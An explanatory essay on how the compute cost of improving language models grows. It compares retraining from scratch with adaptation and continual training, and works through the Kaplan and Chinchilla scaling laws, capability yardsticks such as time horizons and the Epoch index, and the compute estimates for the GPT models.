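# How the cost of improving AI systems grows: retraining and adaptation compared

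## What linear, quadratic and exponential cost mean for AI

The cost of improving an AI system is what a developer spends to make it more capable. Researchers usually count this cost in compute, the amount of calculation used, which they measure in floating-point operations (FLOP, single additions or multiplications) or hours of processor time. In the long run, how the cost grows matters more than its size today. A developer with a steady budget can keep improving its systems indefinitely if each further step in capability costs the same as the last. But if each step costs ten times the last, it has to stop after a few steps unless its budget grows or its methods improve enough to compensate.

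People describe this growth in cost as linear, quadratic or exponential, often loosely. The right word depends on how the developer improves the system, how capability is measured, and which of several costs is meant.

### Retraining and adaptation

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, starts as a network of billions of numbers, called weights, set at random. In pre-training, usually the largest stage, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the network and adjusts the weights so that it gets better at predicting the next word or word fragment. Later stages include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (RL). Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller dataset chosen for a particular purpose. In RL, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Each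 use of the trained model also takes compute, called inference compute.

Retraining means building a new model from random starting weights, which requires paying for pre-training again. Adaptation means improving an existing trained model. It includes fine-tuning and RL, as well as methods that don't change the weights, such as connecting the model to a search engine or letting it work longer on each question. A company can pre-train a new model occasionally and adapt it in between, so an improvement from one release to the next may come from either retraining or adaptation.

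The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes scaling inference compute as widespread among developers. Heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of the same document, reports that capability gains come increasingly from work done after pre-training. Even a well-measured cost curve for pre-training therefore covers a shrinking share of these gains.

### The shapes of cost

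Here *x* is the level of capability and *C* is the cost of reaching it. The table sets the cost of level 1 at one unit in every row, so the rows differ only in how *C* grows with *x*.

| Shape | Formula | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Price of the step from 4 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | C = x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Quadratic | C = x² | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 25 | 9 |
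| Cubic | C = x³ | 1 | 8 | 27 | 64 | 125 | 61 |
| Exponential, doubling | C = 2^(x−1) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| Exponential, tenfold | C = 10^(x−1) | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 9,000 |

Under linear cost, each equal step in capability costs the same. Under quadratic cost, each step costs a fixed amount more than the last (3, 5, 7, 9), and under exponential cost, each step costs a fixed multiple of the last. Quadratic and cubic costs both follow power laws, C = a·xⁿ, where doubling the capability x multiplies the cost C by 2ⁿ from any starting point.

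A cost that grows exponentially is not necessarily very high. The doubling exponential in the table costs less than the quadratic at level 5 and overtakes it only at level 7. A power law with a high enough exponent can cost far more than an exponential over any range that a developer will ever see. If cost rose as the 20th power of capability, level 2 would already cost about a million units, and the tenfold exponential would not catch up until past level 30. An exponential eventually overtakes every power law, but the cost at that point may be beyond any budget.

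Each shape is a straight line on one kind of chart. Linear cost is straight on ordinary axes. A power law is straight when both axes are logarithmic, meaning that equal distances along an axis represent multiplication by the same factor. With cost on the vertical axis, the slope of that line is the exponent. Exponential cost is straight when the cost axis is logarithmic and the capability axis is ordinary.

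That last case often confuses people, because AI companies tend to publish this chart with compute along the bottom, and a rising straight line looks like steady returns. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, discusses the charts that OpenAI released with o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. Accuracy on a hard school mathematics competition rises in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, so each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying compute by the same factor. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar claim in *Three Observations*, a blog post of February 2025, where he wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". Taken literally, this means that cost grows exponentially with intelligence.

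### Four yardsticks

All of this assumes that someone can say what one unit of capability is. Researchers have several candidates.

Prediction loss is the measure closest to the training process. It is the average, over a body of text, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next, so lower is better. With natural logarithms, a loss of 6 means that the model typically gave the right word about one chance in 400, and a loss of 3 means about one in 20. According to Forethought's essay, early OpenAI measurements show that going from 6 to 3 took about a million times the compute. Ord defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, so he counts this as a doubling of accuracy and concludes that compute grows as the 20th power of accuracy. If accuracy were instead defined as the probability given to the right word, the same increase in compute would have made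 the model about twenty times more accurate.

A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of test questions that the model answers correctly. It is the most familiar measure of performance, but a poor one for determining the shape of a curve. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (Lizka, 2026) gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. A rise of 20 percentage points means the model solved 60 more problems, which could reflect a real acceleration in mathematical skill or a single new trick that works on 60 similar problems. Whoever assembled the set also decided, perhaps unintentionally, how many problems to include at each level of difficulty, so equal gains in skill can raise the score by different amounts.

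Epoch's Capabilities Index tries to get round this by combining many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, using 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They suppose that each model *m* has a single capability C_m, and that each benchmark *b* has a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b, related by

score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b)),

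where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that fit all the scores best. Epoch AI, the research institute that publishes the index, stretches the result so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet sits at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. The scale has no maximum, and its zero is arbitrary.

The index has an arbitrary zero, so "twice the capability" has no meaning on it, just as 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C. A claim that cost rises with the square of the index would also be meaningless, because moving the zero would change the exponent. Cost can still be described as exponential in the index, because adding a constant to every score only multiplies every cost by a constant.

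The time horizon does have a real zero. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, took 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, timed skilled people on most of them and estimated the rest, and ran AI agents on the same set. For each agent they fitted

p(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t)),

where *t* is the time a person needs and *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds; o3, from 2025, reached about 110 minutes. Asking for 80% success instead cuts the horizons to between a quarter and a sixth, but they double at almost the same rate (every 204 days against 207). For the shape of a cost curve, then, the choice between those two success rates hardly matters, since it rescales every horizon by roughly the same factor.

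### How the yardstick changes the answer

The formulas for the index and the horizon are nearly the same, except that the index formula uses capability where the horizon formula uses the logarithm of a length of time. Equal steps on the index should therefore multiply the horizon by equal factors, and they roughly do. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* reports a fit above 99%, using values read off a plot of Anthropic's own version of the index.

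Now suppose, as round numbers, that tenfold compute adds ten points to the index and that ten points double the horizon. In points, cost is exponential: +10 costs 10 times as much, +20 costs 100 times, +30 costs 1,000 times. The same three purchases take the horizon from one hour to two, four and eight hours. Eight times the horizon for 1,000 times the compute is a power law, and its exponent is log 10 / log 2, or about 3.3. In symbols, with *P* the points gained, C = C₀·10^(P/10) and h = h₀·2^(P/10), and eliminating *P* gives

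C = C₀ · (h/h₀)^3.32.

Both descriptions apply to the same models and spending, because an exponential function of a quantity's logarithm is a power law in the quantity itself.

The real figures suggest that cost grows less steeply than in the example. Epoch AI reported that when it launched the index, a gain of about five points corresponded to a doubling of the horizon, so tenfold compute would give two doublings and the exponent would fall to about 1.7. This can be checked against the underlying paper, in which Ho and colleagues expect capability to rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute within families of models built to one recipe. The average slope across three generations of Meta's LLaMA models was 0.168 units for each natural-log unit of compute, or roughly nine to eleven index points per tenfold increase. Combined with their formula for the horizon, h = exp(3.69·C_m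 − 4.58), that slope implies that compute rises as the 1.6th power of the horizon, so doubling the horizon would take about three times the compute.

The exponent of 1.6 is uncertain. The slopes for the three LLaMA generations ranged from 0.12 to 0.20, which gives exponents from about 1.4 to 2.3. A more serious problem is that the models used to derive the horizon formula differed in algorithms, later training and inference compute as well as in pre-training. The formula therefore does not show that a point gained through pre-training alone lengthens the horizon as much as an average point did.

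Lizka is more willing to trust time horizons than most scores, because they estimate a real-world quantity. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, disagrees. He suspects that the horizon grows exponentially because of how people work, since the time a person needs rises steeply as a task gets harder for them. Some data from METR, the research organisation behind the measure, fit this suspicion. On a small set of its internal software tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, so a task's length depends on who is timed. Lewis also notes that taking the horizon as a direct measure of capability leads to an odd result, in which the step from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is a larger advance than everything in the history of computing up to Opus 4.5.

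His objection also applies to the index, since its equal intervals come from the choice of the logistic function. On balance, his scepticism seems justified, because "cost is exponential" is a definite claim only if the speaker specifies the performance scale. Some statements hold on any scale that ranks models in the same order. For example, if retraining takes ten times as much compute as adaptation to get from one level of performance to another, relabelling the axis doesn't change that ratio. Someone who cares about a practical result, such as whether a system can do a day's programming unaided, can also ask what that result costs without using a general scale.

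### Curves that flatten because the test runs out

A score that cannot exceed 100% has to level off, however much the models improve. Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 1 in the logistic formula, and each model in a series uses ten times the compute of the last to gain one unit of capability. If the first model is three units below the benchmark's difficulty, the scores are 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. The two middle steps each add 23 percentage points, and the last adds 7. Somebody plotting only the scores would conclude that progress had sped up and then stalled, although every model gained the same amount of capability for the same tenfold increase in compute.

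The ceiling can also be below 100%, because some questions have wrong answer keys. The floor can be above zero, since guessing on four-option questions earns 25%. The original GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, as Ho and colleagues point out, even though GPT-2 was a much better model.

A curve may flatten because returns are really falling, or only because scores are approaching the test's maximum. Giving the same models a harder test, on which they score near the middle of the range, can distinguish the two. If the gaps between the models don't shrink on the harder test, the old test was too easy to measure the later improvements.

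### One-off, cumulative and per-use cost

Suppose the yardstick is settled. "The cost" can still mean at least three things.

A developer pays for a training run once, and the cost does not depend on how many people later use the model.

The total cost of a series of updates can grow at a different rate from the cost of each update. If every update costs the same, the total grows linearly with the number of updates. If the first costs one unit, the second two, the third three and so on, ten updates cost 55 units and *n* updates cost n(n+1)/2, so the total grows quadratically even though the cost per update grows only linearly. When the cost per update grows exponentially, adding up the updates makes little difference. Five updates costing 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units cost 11,111 in total, only about a tenth more than the last update alone. An argument that confuses the cost of the latest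 update with the total can therefore mistake linear growth for quadratic growth, or the reverse.

A developer can often choose between paying once for better training and paying for more inference compute every time someone uses the system. If $10 million of extra training does as much good as one extra cent of compute per question, the two options cost the same at a billion questions, and the extra cent is cheaper below that number. The o1 charts show accuracy rising with the logarithm of compute in both training and use. The two lines look similar, but the developer pays for the training compute once and for the inference compute with every question. Altman's formula adds the two expenses together in the phrase "train and run".

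### Cost per step and progress per year

A cost curve shows how much the next improvement will cost, but not how soon anyone will make it. According to estimates in Forethought's essay, GPT-3 used about 70 times the compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times the compute of GPT-3. OpenAI took a little over a year to make the first jump and almost three years to make the second. Progress per year therefore slowed, even though each 70-fold increase in compute still produced one new generation, which is a crude measure of progress.

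The yearly rate of progress alone also does not show how the cost of each gain is changing. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best models gained about 8 index points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year after it. Better methods may have made each point cheaper, or developers may have raised their spending faster. Lewis suspects that part of the speed-up comes from a change in the benchmarks. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* in February 2026, Ord described steady gains that required exponentially increasing inputs and concluded that such gains must eventually run out. That conclusion depends on a limit to the inputs as well as on how fast the required inputs grow.

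Falling prices also cause confusion. Altman wrote in the same post, quoted by Willison (2025), that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. That figure is for a fixed level of capability, which can become cheaper to use every year while each new level costs more to reach than the one before.

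## Training a larger model from scratch

OpenAI trained each of its early GPT models from random weights, with a much larger training run each time. According to estimates in Forethought's essay, GPT-2 took about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, GPT-3 about 3 × 10²³ and GPT-4 about 2 × 10²⁵. When runs grow this quickly, discarding the old weights wastes very little compute. GPT-3's run used about 1.5% as much compute as GPT-4's, so building GPT-4 on top of GPT-3 could hardly have saved more than that. Retraining is expensive because the next run is so much larger, and a run's size depends on how many weights the network has and how much text it learns from.

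### Six operations per parameter per token

Researchers also call the weights parameters. They write *N* for the number of parameters and *D* for the number of training tokens, the words or word fragments in the text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a paper from OpenAI, worked out how much arithmetic each token requires. In the forward pass, where the network makes its prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which comes to 2N operations. A backward pass then calculates how a small change in each parameter would have altered the error, and this takes about twice as much arithmetic, or 4N operations. Each token therefore costs about 6N operations, and the whole run costs

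C ≈ 6·N·D.

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. The rule gives 6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹), or 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, which matches the estimate above.

The 6ND rule leaves out some smaller terms, such as the computation that relates each token to the others in the same passage. That computation is minor when passages are short, as they were in 2020. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) made a fuller count for six models with 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and the result never differed from 6ND by more than about 10%.

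### Why doubling the model quadruples the compute

If the amount of training text stays fixed, compute rises in proportion to model size. For a while, the industry scaled models roughly this way. GPT-3 and three other leading models listed by Hoffmann and colleagues ranged from 175 billion to 530 billion parameters, but all four were trained on 270 to 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann's team, at the AI laboratory DeepMind, wanted to know whether such models were too large for the amount of text they had been trained on. They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and looked for the combination that gave the lowest loss for a given amount of compute. One of their three methods fixed the compute and varied the model size, so larger models got fewer tokens. The best size lay between models too small to make full use of the text and models too large to learn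 enough before the compute ran out. That size grew as compute to the power 0.49, and the best number of tokens grew as compute to the power 0.51. Of the other two methods, one gave exponents of 0.50 for both, and the other gave 0.46 for size and 0.54 for tokens.

Parameters and tokens should therefore grow roughly in step, and the first two methods put the ratio at about 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting D = 20N into the rule gives

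C ≈ 6·N·(20·N) = 120·N².

Compute now rises with the square of model size, so doubling the model's size takes four times the compute. The team's projections follow this closely: 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP for a model with 1 billion parameters, 1.2 × 10²² for 10 billion and 1.3 × 10²⁶ for a trillion.

To test the result, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with about as much compute as its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. It also needed less compute to run because it was a quarter of the size.

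The quadratic relation between compute and model size is well supported, but it doesn't show that the cost of capability grows quadratically. Model size is an input, and capability can't be inferred from it, since Chinchilla was smaller than Gopher but performed better.

Many recent models contain a large number of sub-networks and use only a few of them on each token. For these models, the *N* in 6ND counts only the parameters in use, so compute does not necessarily grow with the square of total parameters. *Model size scaling in 2023–2031* (Nesov, 2026), a forum post that estimates model sizes from the hardware likely to be available, projects 24-fold growth in total parameters between the largest models of 2026 and 2028. Squaring that growth would give a 576-fold increase in compute, but the post projects only a 15-fold increase because most of the added parameters are not used on any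 given token.

### The law of 2020

How far does the loss fall when a developer pays for more compute? Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and fitted

L = (C₀/C)^0.050,

where *L* is the loss and C₀ is a constant. Doubling the compute lowers the loss by 3.4%, and ten times the compute lowers it by 11%. To halve the loss, compute has to rise by a factor of 2^(1/0.050), which is 2²⁰, or 1,048,576.

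This is the source of Ord's million-fold and 20th-power figures. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he pointed out that developers had already achieved one halving by multiplying compute a million-fold. He said the next would take another million-fold increase, and the one after that would probably be out of reach. The million-fold figure depends heavily on the fitted exponent. Kaplan's team also derived the exponent indirectly, from their measurements of model size and training time, and got 0.054. They considered the two values in excellent agreement, but with 0.054, a halving takes only about a 380,000-fold increase in compute.

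Their advice on how to spend the compute has held up less well than the law itself. They recommended putting most of any increase into size, so that a developer with ten times the compute would train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this looks odd beside their other results, in which extra data lowered the loss faster than the same proportional increase in parameters. Kaplan's team favoured size because larger models learned more from each token. Hoffmann and colleagues trace much of their disagreement with Kaplan's team to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights and which developers lower gradually over a run. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every model, regardless of how much text it was trained on. A run stopped partway through a long schedule ends with a higher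 loss than one planned to finish at that point, and this distorted the comparison between size and text. Most of the 2020 models were also very small, many with fewer than 100 million parameters.

### The part of the loss that no model can remove

Text is not fully predictable. After "she ordered a cup of", the next word might be "tea" or "coffee", and even a perfect model could only give each its proper probability. The lowest achievable loss is therefore above zero. Kaplan's formula has no such floor, although his team acknowledged that the trend would have to level off for this reason. Hoffmann and colleagues included one:

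L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

The 1.69 is the irreducible loss. The second term is the loss added by the limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by the limited amount of training text. For Chinchilla, these two terms are about 0.08 and 0.16, which brings the total loss to 1.94, about 87% of it irreducible. According to this formula, no amount of compute could halve the total to 0.97, because that is below the irreducible loss.

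A developer can still halve the reducible loss, the 0.25 above the floor, by halving both the size penalty and the data penalty. Halving the size penalty takes 2^(1/0.34) = 7.7 times the parameters, and halving the data penalty takes 2^(1/0.28) = 11.9 times the tokens. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so it rises by 7.7 × 11.9, or about 91 times. Cost therefore grows in proportion to 1/(reducible loss)^6.5.

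The constants in that formula turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points by reading positions and colours off a published chart, and fitted the formula again:

L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366.

"Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt" (2024) re-estimated the constants in the 2022 paper's scaling law. The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the 2022 paper's other methods and Chinchilla itself used about 20. The stated margins of error were also so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. These problems arose because the published exponents were rounded and the fitting program stopped too early. It stopped early because it averaged the errors over data points instead of adding them up, as one of the 2022 paper's lead authors has since confirmed.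 The new constants give about 20 tokens per parameter, consistent with the other methods.

The re-fitted exponents also reduce the factor by which compute must grow to halve the reducible loss, from 91 to 2^(1/0.348 + 1/0.366), or about 49. Shifting both exponents up or down by their standard error moves this factor between about 40 and 60. The re-fit seems clearly preferable to the original, though it rests on data that someone had to read from the colours of a chart, with a precision of about 0.01 in the loss.

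### Why one halving costs a million-fold and another fifty-fold

For large models, the Chinchilla law predicts that a given fall in the whole loss takes more compute than Kaplan's 2020 law does, even though its headline figure is much smaller. That figure is smaller mainly because it is for a smaller improvement. Halving Chinchilla's reducible loss lowers the whole loss from 1.94 to 1.81, or about 6%. This takes 91 times the compute under the Chinchilla formula with its original constants, but would take only about four times if Kaplan's law still held at that scale.

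The table shows how much each law predicts loss will fall for a given increase in compute, assuming the developer divides the compute well between parameters and text.

| Increase in compute | Whole loss, Kaplan and colleagues | Reducible loss, Hoffmann and colleagues | Reducible loss, Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3% | 10% | 12% |
| 10-fold | 11% | 30% | 34% |
| 70-fold | 19% | 48% | 53% |
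| 1,000,000-fold | 50% | 88% | 91% |

The million-fold figure fairly describes what happened in small models as their loss fell from 6 to 3, well above any floor, but it is a poor forecast. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that their compute law would conflict with their data law at around 9 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and had to break down by then. That was far beyond their own experiments, but GPT-3's training compute came within a factor of three of it the same year. The 2020 law is a good example of why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats any scaling law as a local model of a particular range of experiments.

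The fifty-fold figure is the better guide to later training runs because it comes from larger models and allows for the floor. But it depends on an estimate of the floor, which nobody can observe directly, and a small error in that estimate causes a large error in how much improvement appears to remain. The two versions of the Chinchilla formula agree to within 2% on Chinchilla's total loss, but one puts 0.25 of that loss above the floor and the other puts 0.16.

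Ord argues from the Chinchilla results that cost grows faster than any power law, because the line of best results bends when both axes of the chart are logarithmic. This is true of the total loss, since the cost of reaching its floor is infinite. But a power law plus a constant always bends this way, so the bend doesn't show that the reducible loss (the part above the floor) has stopped following a power law.

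### From GPT-4 to the models of 2026

Under the Chinchilla law, a 70-fold increase in compute should cut the reducible loss by about half. If OpenAI's models had followed this law, the reducible loss would have roughly halved with each generation from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They followed it only loosely, since GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter.

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, used about ten times GPT-4's compute. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that no single cluster had enough compute, so the company had to spread the training over several. It also lists prices 10 to 15 times those of GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, probably because of the network's size.

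GPT-4.5 had a cool reception. Ord told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI had played down the release and soon announced the model's retirement. He took this as evidence that returns had worsened after GPT-4, but acknowledged that not everyone agreed. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, Josh You of Epoch AI believes that OpenAI was alarmed to find GPT-4.5 worse at programming than a smaller model from Anthropic.

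Some of the disappointment came from expecting too much. On a logarithmic scale, a tenfold increase is only about half of a 70-fold one, so even if the law held exactly, people should have expected about half a generation's improvement. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow tried to check whether GPT-4.5 fell short of that. Meta released eight Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, within eight months of 2024, so its methods probably changed little between them. The trend in their benchmark scores therefore shows roughly how much extra pre-training compute improves performance. GPT-4.5 scored at least as high as that trend predicts. The comparison assumes that OpenAI's models improve with compute at the same rate as Meta's, but it is more direct evidence than the way a product was launched.

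GPT-4.5 could have improved as much as the trend predicted and still not been worth its cost, because researchers had found cheaper ways to get the same improvement later in training. tmychow gives the same reason for most leading models having been smaller than GPT-4. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) illustrates this with rough numbers. Developers had typically spent a hundred times as much on pre-training as on everything after it, for example $200 million and $2 million. With new reinforcement-learning methods, they could spend the same $2 million after pre-training and only $20 million on pre-training, and still get equal performance.

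Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, making it the first numbered GPT to use less than its predecessor. Transformer estimates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to follow the earlier trend. Epoch's comparison covers only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on research compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably cost more to develop overall than GPT-4.5.

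For the leading closed models of 2026 there seem to be no official figures, only outside estimates of varying quality.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4 × 10²¹ | Estimate in Forethought's essay |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ | Same; agrees with 6ND |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | Same |
| GPT-4.5 | about 2 × 10²⁶ | Ten times GPT-4 |
| GPT-5 | probably below GPT-4.5 | Epoch AI |
| Grok 4 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI |
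| Largest models of 2026 | about 1.3 × 10²⁷ | Nesov's guess |

In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's xAI, as the largest known training run. Epoch estimated that the compute used to train frontier language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a 70-fold increase takes a little over two and a half years. Nesov's figure is one analyst's inference, and he applies it only tentatively to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If he is right, the largest models of 2026 used about 65 times GPT-4's compute, so the industry took about three years to make another increase of roughly 70-fold.

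Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. It reasoned that the later stages of training were still small, but that if developers kept multiplying them, they would make up a large part of the cost in little more than a year. OpenAI has since begun to release GPT-6, but no published compute figure seems to show whether the forecast was right.

### Are the returns poor?

Ord calls this "extremely poor returns to scale". He notes that computer scientists usually regard a problem as tractable if its cost follows a power law, but they have in mind exponents of up to about 3, and here the exponent is 20. In his view, better algorithms lower the cost of reaching any given loss but don't change the exponent. He adds that in most fields, people who needed 70 times the resources for each visible improvement would conclude that their approach was failing.

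The exponent of 20 is the weakest part of this case because it depends on treating one divided by the loss as accuracy. Kaplan and colleagues show the problem with a thought experiment. Suppose someone attaches a string of random characters to every test passage. No model can predict the random characters, so every model's loss rises by the same amount, although none has become worse at language. If the added loss is 3, the million-fold increase in compute that took the loss from 6 to 3 now takes it from 9 to 6. Accuracy on Ord's definition then rises by half instead of doubling, and the 20th power becomes a 34th power. Ordinary text is also partly unpredictable, which sets a floor on the loss. Kaplan's team therefore suggested that the distance above this floor was more meaningful, and that even a small reduction in it might greatly improve quality.

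Chinchilla offers some support for this. Its loss on a standard collection of Wikipedia articles was 1.97, about 4% lower than Gopher's 2.05. On BIG-bench, a set of varied reasoning and knowledge tasks, it averaged 65.1% against Gopher's 54.4%. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that Chinchilla trained on four times as much text as Gopher and may have seen some of the test articles. If so, the 10.7-point gain on BIG-bench came with a real improvement in loss of less than 4%.

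Measuring progress by time horizon, the length of the tasks a model can complete, changes the picture more. On the rough estimate in the previous section, compute rises as about the 1.6th power of the time horizon. A 70-fold increase in compute would then lengthen the time horizon about 14 times, or between 6 and 21 times given the spread between model families. The estimate probably overstates the gain from pre-training, but most people would notice a tenfold increase in task length.

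Kaplan's team also warned that a smooth fall in loss can hide sudden changes in ability, much as you can't tell from a country's growth rate which technologies produced it. This is often taken as good news about scaling, but it also means that a developer who can predict the next model's loss precisely may not know whether it will be any good at programming. GPT-4.5, for example, was apparently disappointing at programming.

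Ord concedes that practical benefits may grow faster than technical measures, and that income could even rise faster than spending, in which case a company would be right to invest as much as it could. His argument about budgets does not depend on the exponent of 20. If prices stay the same, scaling up a $200 million pre-training run 70-fold costs $14 billion, and a second 70-fold increase costs almost $1 trillion. Whether the first increase is a good investment depends on how much the resulting model can earn, which a scaling law does not predict. No company could afford the second unless compute became much cheaper or a much smaller run could do the same work.

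### When text runs short

The Chinchilla law assumes that a developer can always find more text. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model of 10 trillion parameters would need 216 trillion tokens, about 150 times what Chinchilla was trained on.

If a developer has Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens and can get no more, the data penalty in the formula stays at 0.16 however large the network becomes. Even an infinitely large model would remove only the size penalty of 0.08, which is about a third of the reducible loss, or just over half with the re-fitted constants. Compute would rise only in proportion to model size, as it did before Chinchilla, but each added parameter would reduce the loss by less than the one before.

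Developers can train a model on the same text several times. The experiments by Hoffmann and colleagues provide little evidence about the effects of repetition, because their models saw almost all of their training text only once. Nesov expects the shortage of fresh text to affect the largest models from 2027. He assumes that developers will make up for it partly by repeating text and partly by building larger networks than they otherwise would. In his projection for 2031, the supply of fresh text is 15 times too small, so the model is about four times the ideal size and trains on its text about four times over. He thinks repetition works tolerably well up to four or five passes. On these assumptions, the improvement from 2028 to 2031 would be about two-thirds of the improvement from 2026 to 2028, unless someone finds a better method by then or very large models have advantages that the loss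 doesn't measure.

Researchers also disagree about how much text a model needs. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bi and others in which higher-quality text lowered the best number of tokens per parameter. The discussion under Nesov's post includes an argument for the Farseer law, a newer formula in which that number rises as models grow. If Farseer is right, compute grows faster than the square of model size, and text runs out sooner. Nesov expects the number of tokens per parameter to stay roughly constant for a given design, but admits that this is mostly a prior belief. It isn't yet clear which view is right. The Farseer experiments stop at about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and within that range the Chinchilla formula accounts for more than 99% of the variation, although its errors follow a pattern at both ends. Applying either formula to the largest models of 2026 means extrapolating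 by a factor of about 400,000 in compute.

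## Keeping a model current: repeated retraining against continual training

A developer loses almost nothing by starting again from random weights when each training run is 70 times the size of the last. The waste is much greater when the new run is barely larger than the old one, as when a developer has a good model and only wants it to cover the latest news, software and research. Retraining then repeats the training on all the text that the old model has already learned from. In *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of the field, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) consider this impractical for frequent updates. The alternative is continual training, which keeps the existing weights and trains them further as new text arrives.

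### The running totals

Suppose new text arrives in equal batches and the model stays the same size. Training compute is then proportional to the amount of text, and training on one batch takes one unit of compute. A developer who retrains on everything collected so far uses 1 unit for the first version, 2 for the second and 3 for the third, so the total after *T* updates is T(T + 1)/2, which grows quadratically. Training only on the new text uses one unit each time, so the total grows linearly. Twelve monthly updates take 78 units with full retraining and 12 with training only on the new text.

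Developers who train continually usually mix in some old text, which is called replay. If old text makes up half of every batch, each new unit of text comes with an old one, so twelve updates of one unit each require training on 24 units (strictly 23, since the first update has nothing to replay). If old text makes up a quarter, the total is 16. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the same overheads, with twice the compute per new token for a half and 1.33 times for a quarter. Both totals grow linearly with the number of updates, because the amount of replay per update doesn't depend on how much old text has accumulated.

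If the developer replays the whole history at every update, total training again grows quadratically with the number of updates. Update *t* trains on *t* units, as in retraining, so twelve updates again train on 78 units in total. Keeping the old weights therefore saves no compute by itself. The developer saves compute only by skipping most of the old text or needing fewer passes over it.

Real developers start with a large corpus, so the table adds a case that starts with 100 units of text. This case excludes the cost of the original model, which the developer has already trained under every policy.

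| Policy | Twelve updates, no starting corpus | Twelve updates, starting corpus of 100 | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on new text only | 12 | 12 | Linear |
| Replay old text as a quarter of each batch | 16 | 16 | Linear |
| Replay old text as half of each batch | 24 | 24 | Linear |
| Train on all text so far, from old or new weights | 78 | 1,278 | Quadratic |
| Retrain on all text, enlarging the model in step | 650 | 1,363 | Cubic |

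When the starting corpus is included, monthly retraining takes 53 times as much compute as training with half replay. Of the 1,278 units, 1,200 come from training on the starting corpus twelve times, and only 78 come from the quadratic term. The total therefore looks linear for years, growing by a little over 100 units per update. The quadratic term equals the starting corpus's contribution only after about 200 updates.

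In the last row of the table, the model grows in proportion to its training text, following the Chinchilla advice. Update *t* then trains a model *t* times the original size on *t* units of text, which takes *t*² units of compute. The total over T updates is T(T + 1)(2T + 1)/6, which grows as the cube of T.

### Forgetting

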